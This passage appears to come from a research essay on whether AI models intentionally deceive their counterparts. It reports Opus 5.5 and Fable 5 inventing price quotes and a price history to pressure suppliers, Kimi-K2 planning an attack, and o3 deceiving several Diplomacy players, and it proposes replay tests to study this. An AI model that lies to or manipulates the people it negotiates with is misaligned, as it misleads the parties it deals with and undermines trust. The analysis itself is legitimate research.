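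Still, the instruction to do whatever it takes can't fully explain the false quotes, since GPT-6 Astra had the same task and didn't lie. The prompt may have permitted lies that only some models were inclined to tell. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence that forbids false statements and counting the false quotes that remain. Counts would also be more useful than a few memorable emails, which could show only a model's worst behavior.

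### Signs that a model considered its partner's beliefs

A false quote works by changing what the supplier believes about the buyer's alternatives. Opus 5.5's reasoning, quoted above, includes price calculations but nothing about whether the supplier would believe the prices. Kimi-K2's diary was about units. Cicero's remark that England thought it had French support was more explicit about a partner's false belief than either.

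Turning three weeks into months is perhaps the best hint that Opus 5.5 was modeling the supplier's beliefs. The longer history doesn't change the price Opus 5.5 was asking for, and its only obvious use is to make the story more convincing. But people add such details when they bargain, and Opus 5.5 could have learned the habit from their emails. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the same basic tactic in Fable 5, which told a supplier that a competing distributor was "quoting lower". A tactic that recurs across models looks at least as much like a stock phrase as a new calculation about each supplier.

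The cases give good evidence of the models' intentions. Kimi-K2 planned its attack, and Opus 5.5 knew that its price history was made up. The strongest candidate for evidence that a model tracked other players' beliefs is o3's long-running deception of several players at once. A single message based on a wrong assumption about what Germany had heard could have ruined the plan. Without o3's reasoning or a test that changes what Germany knows, though, this case doesn't establish that o3 tracked those beliefs.

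Such a test would take fairly little computation, because Duffy and colleagues' software can replay one phase of a game between 30 and 120 times using about an eightieth of the text that whole games would need. Researchers could replay a phase in which o3 is about to reassure Germany, and add a message showing that Germany has already discovered the plot. For the vending machine, they could have the new supplier mention that it has seen the old distributor's price list. A model that was trying to create a false belief should then drop the invented price history or change its story.
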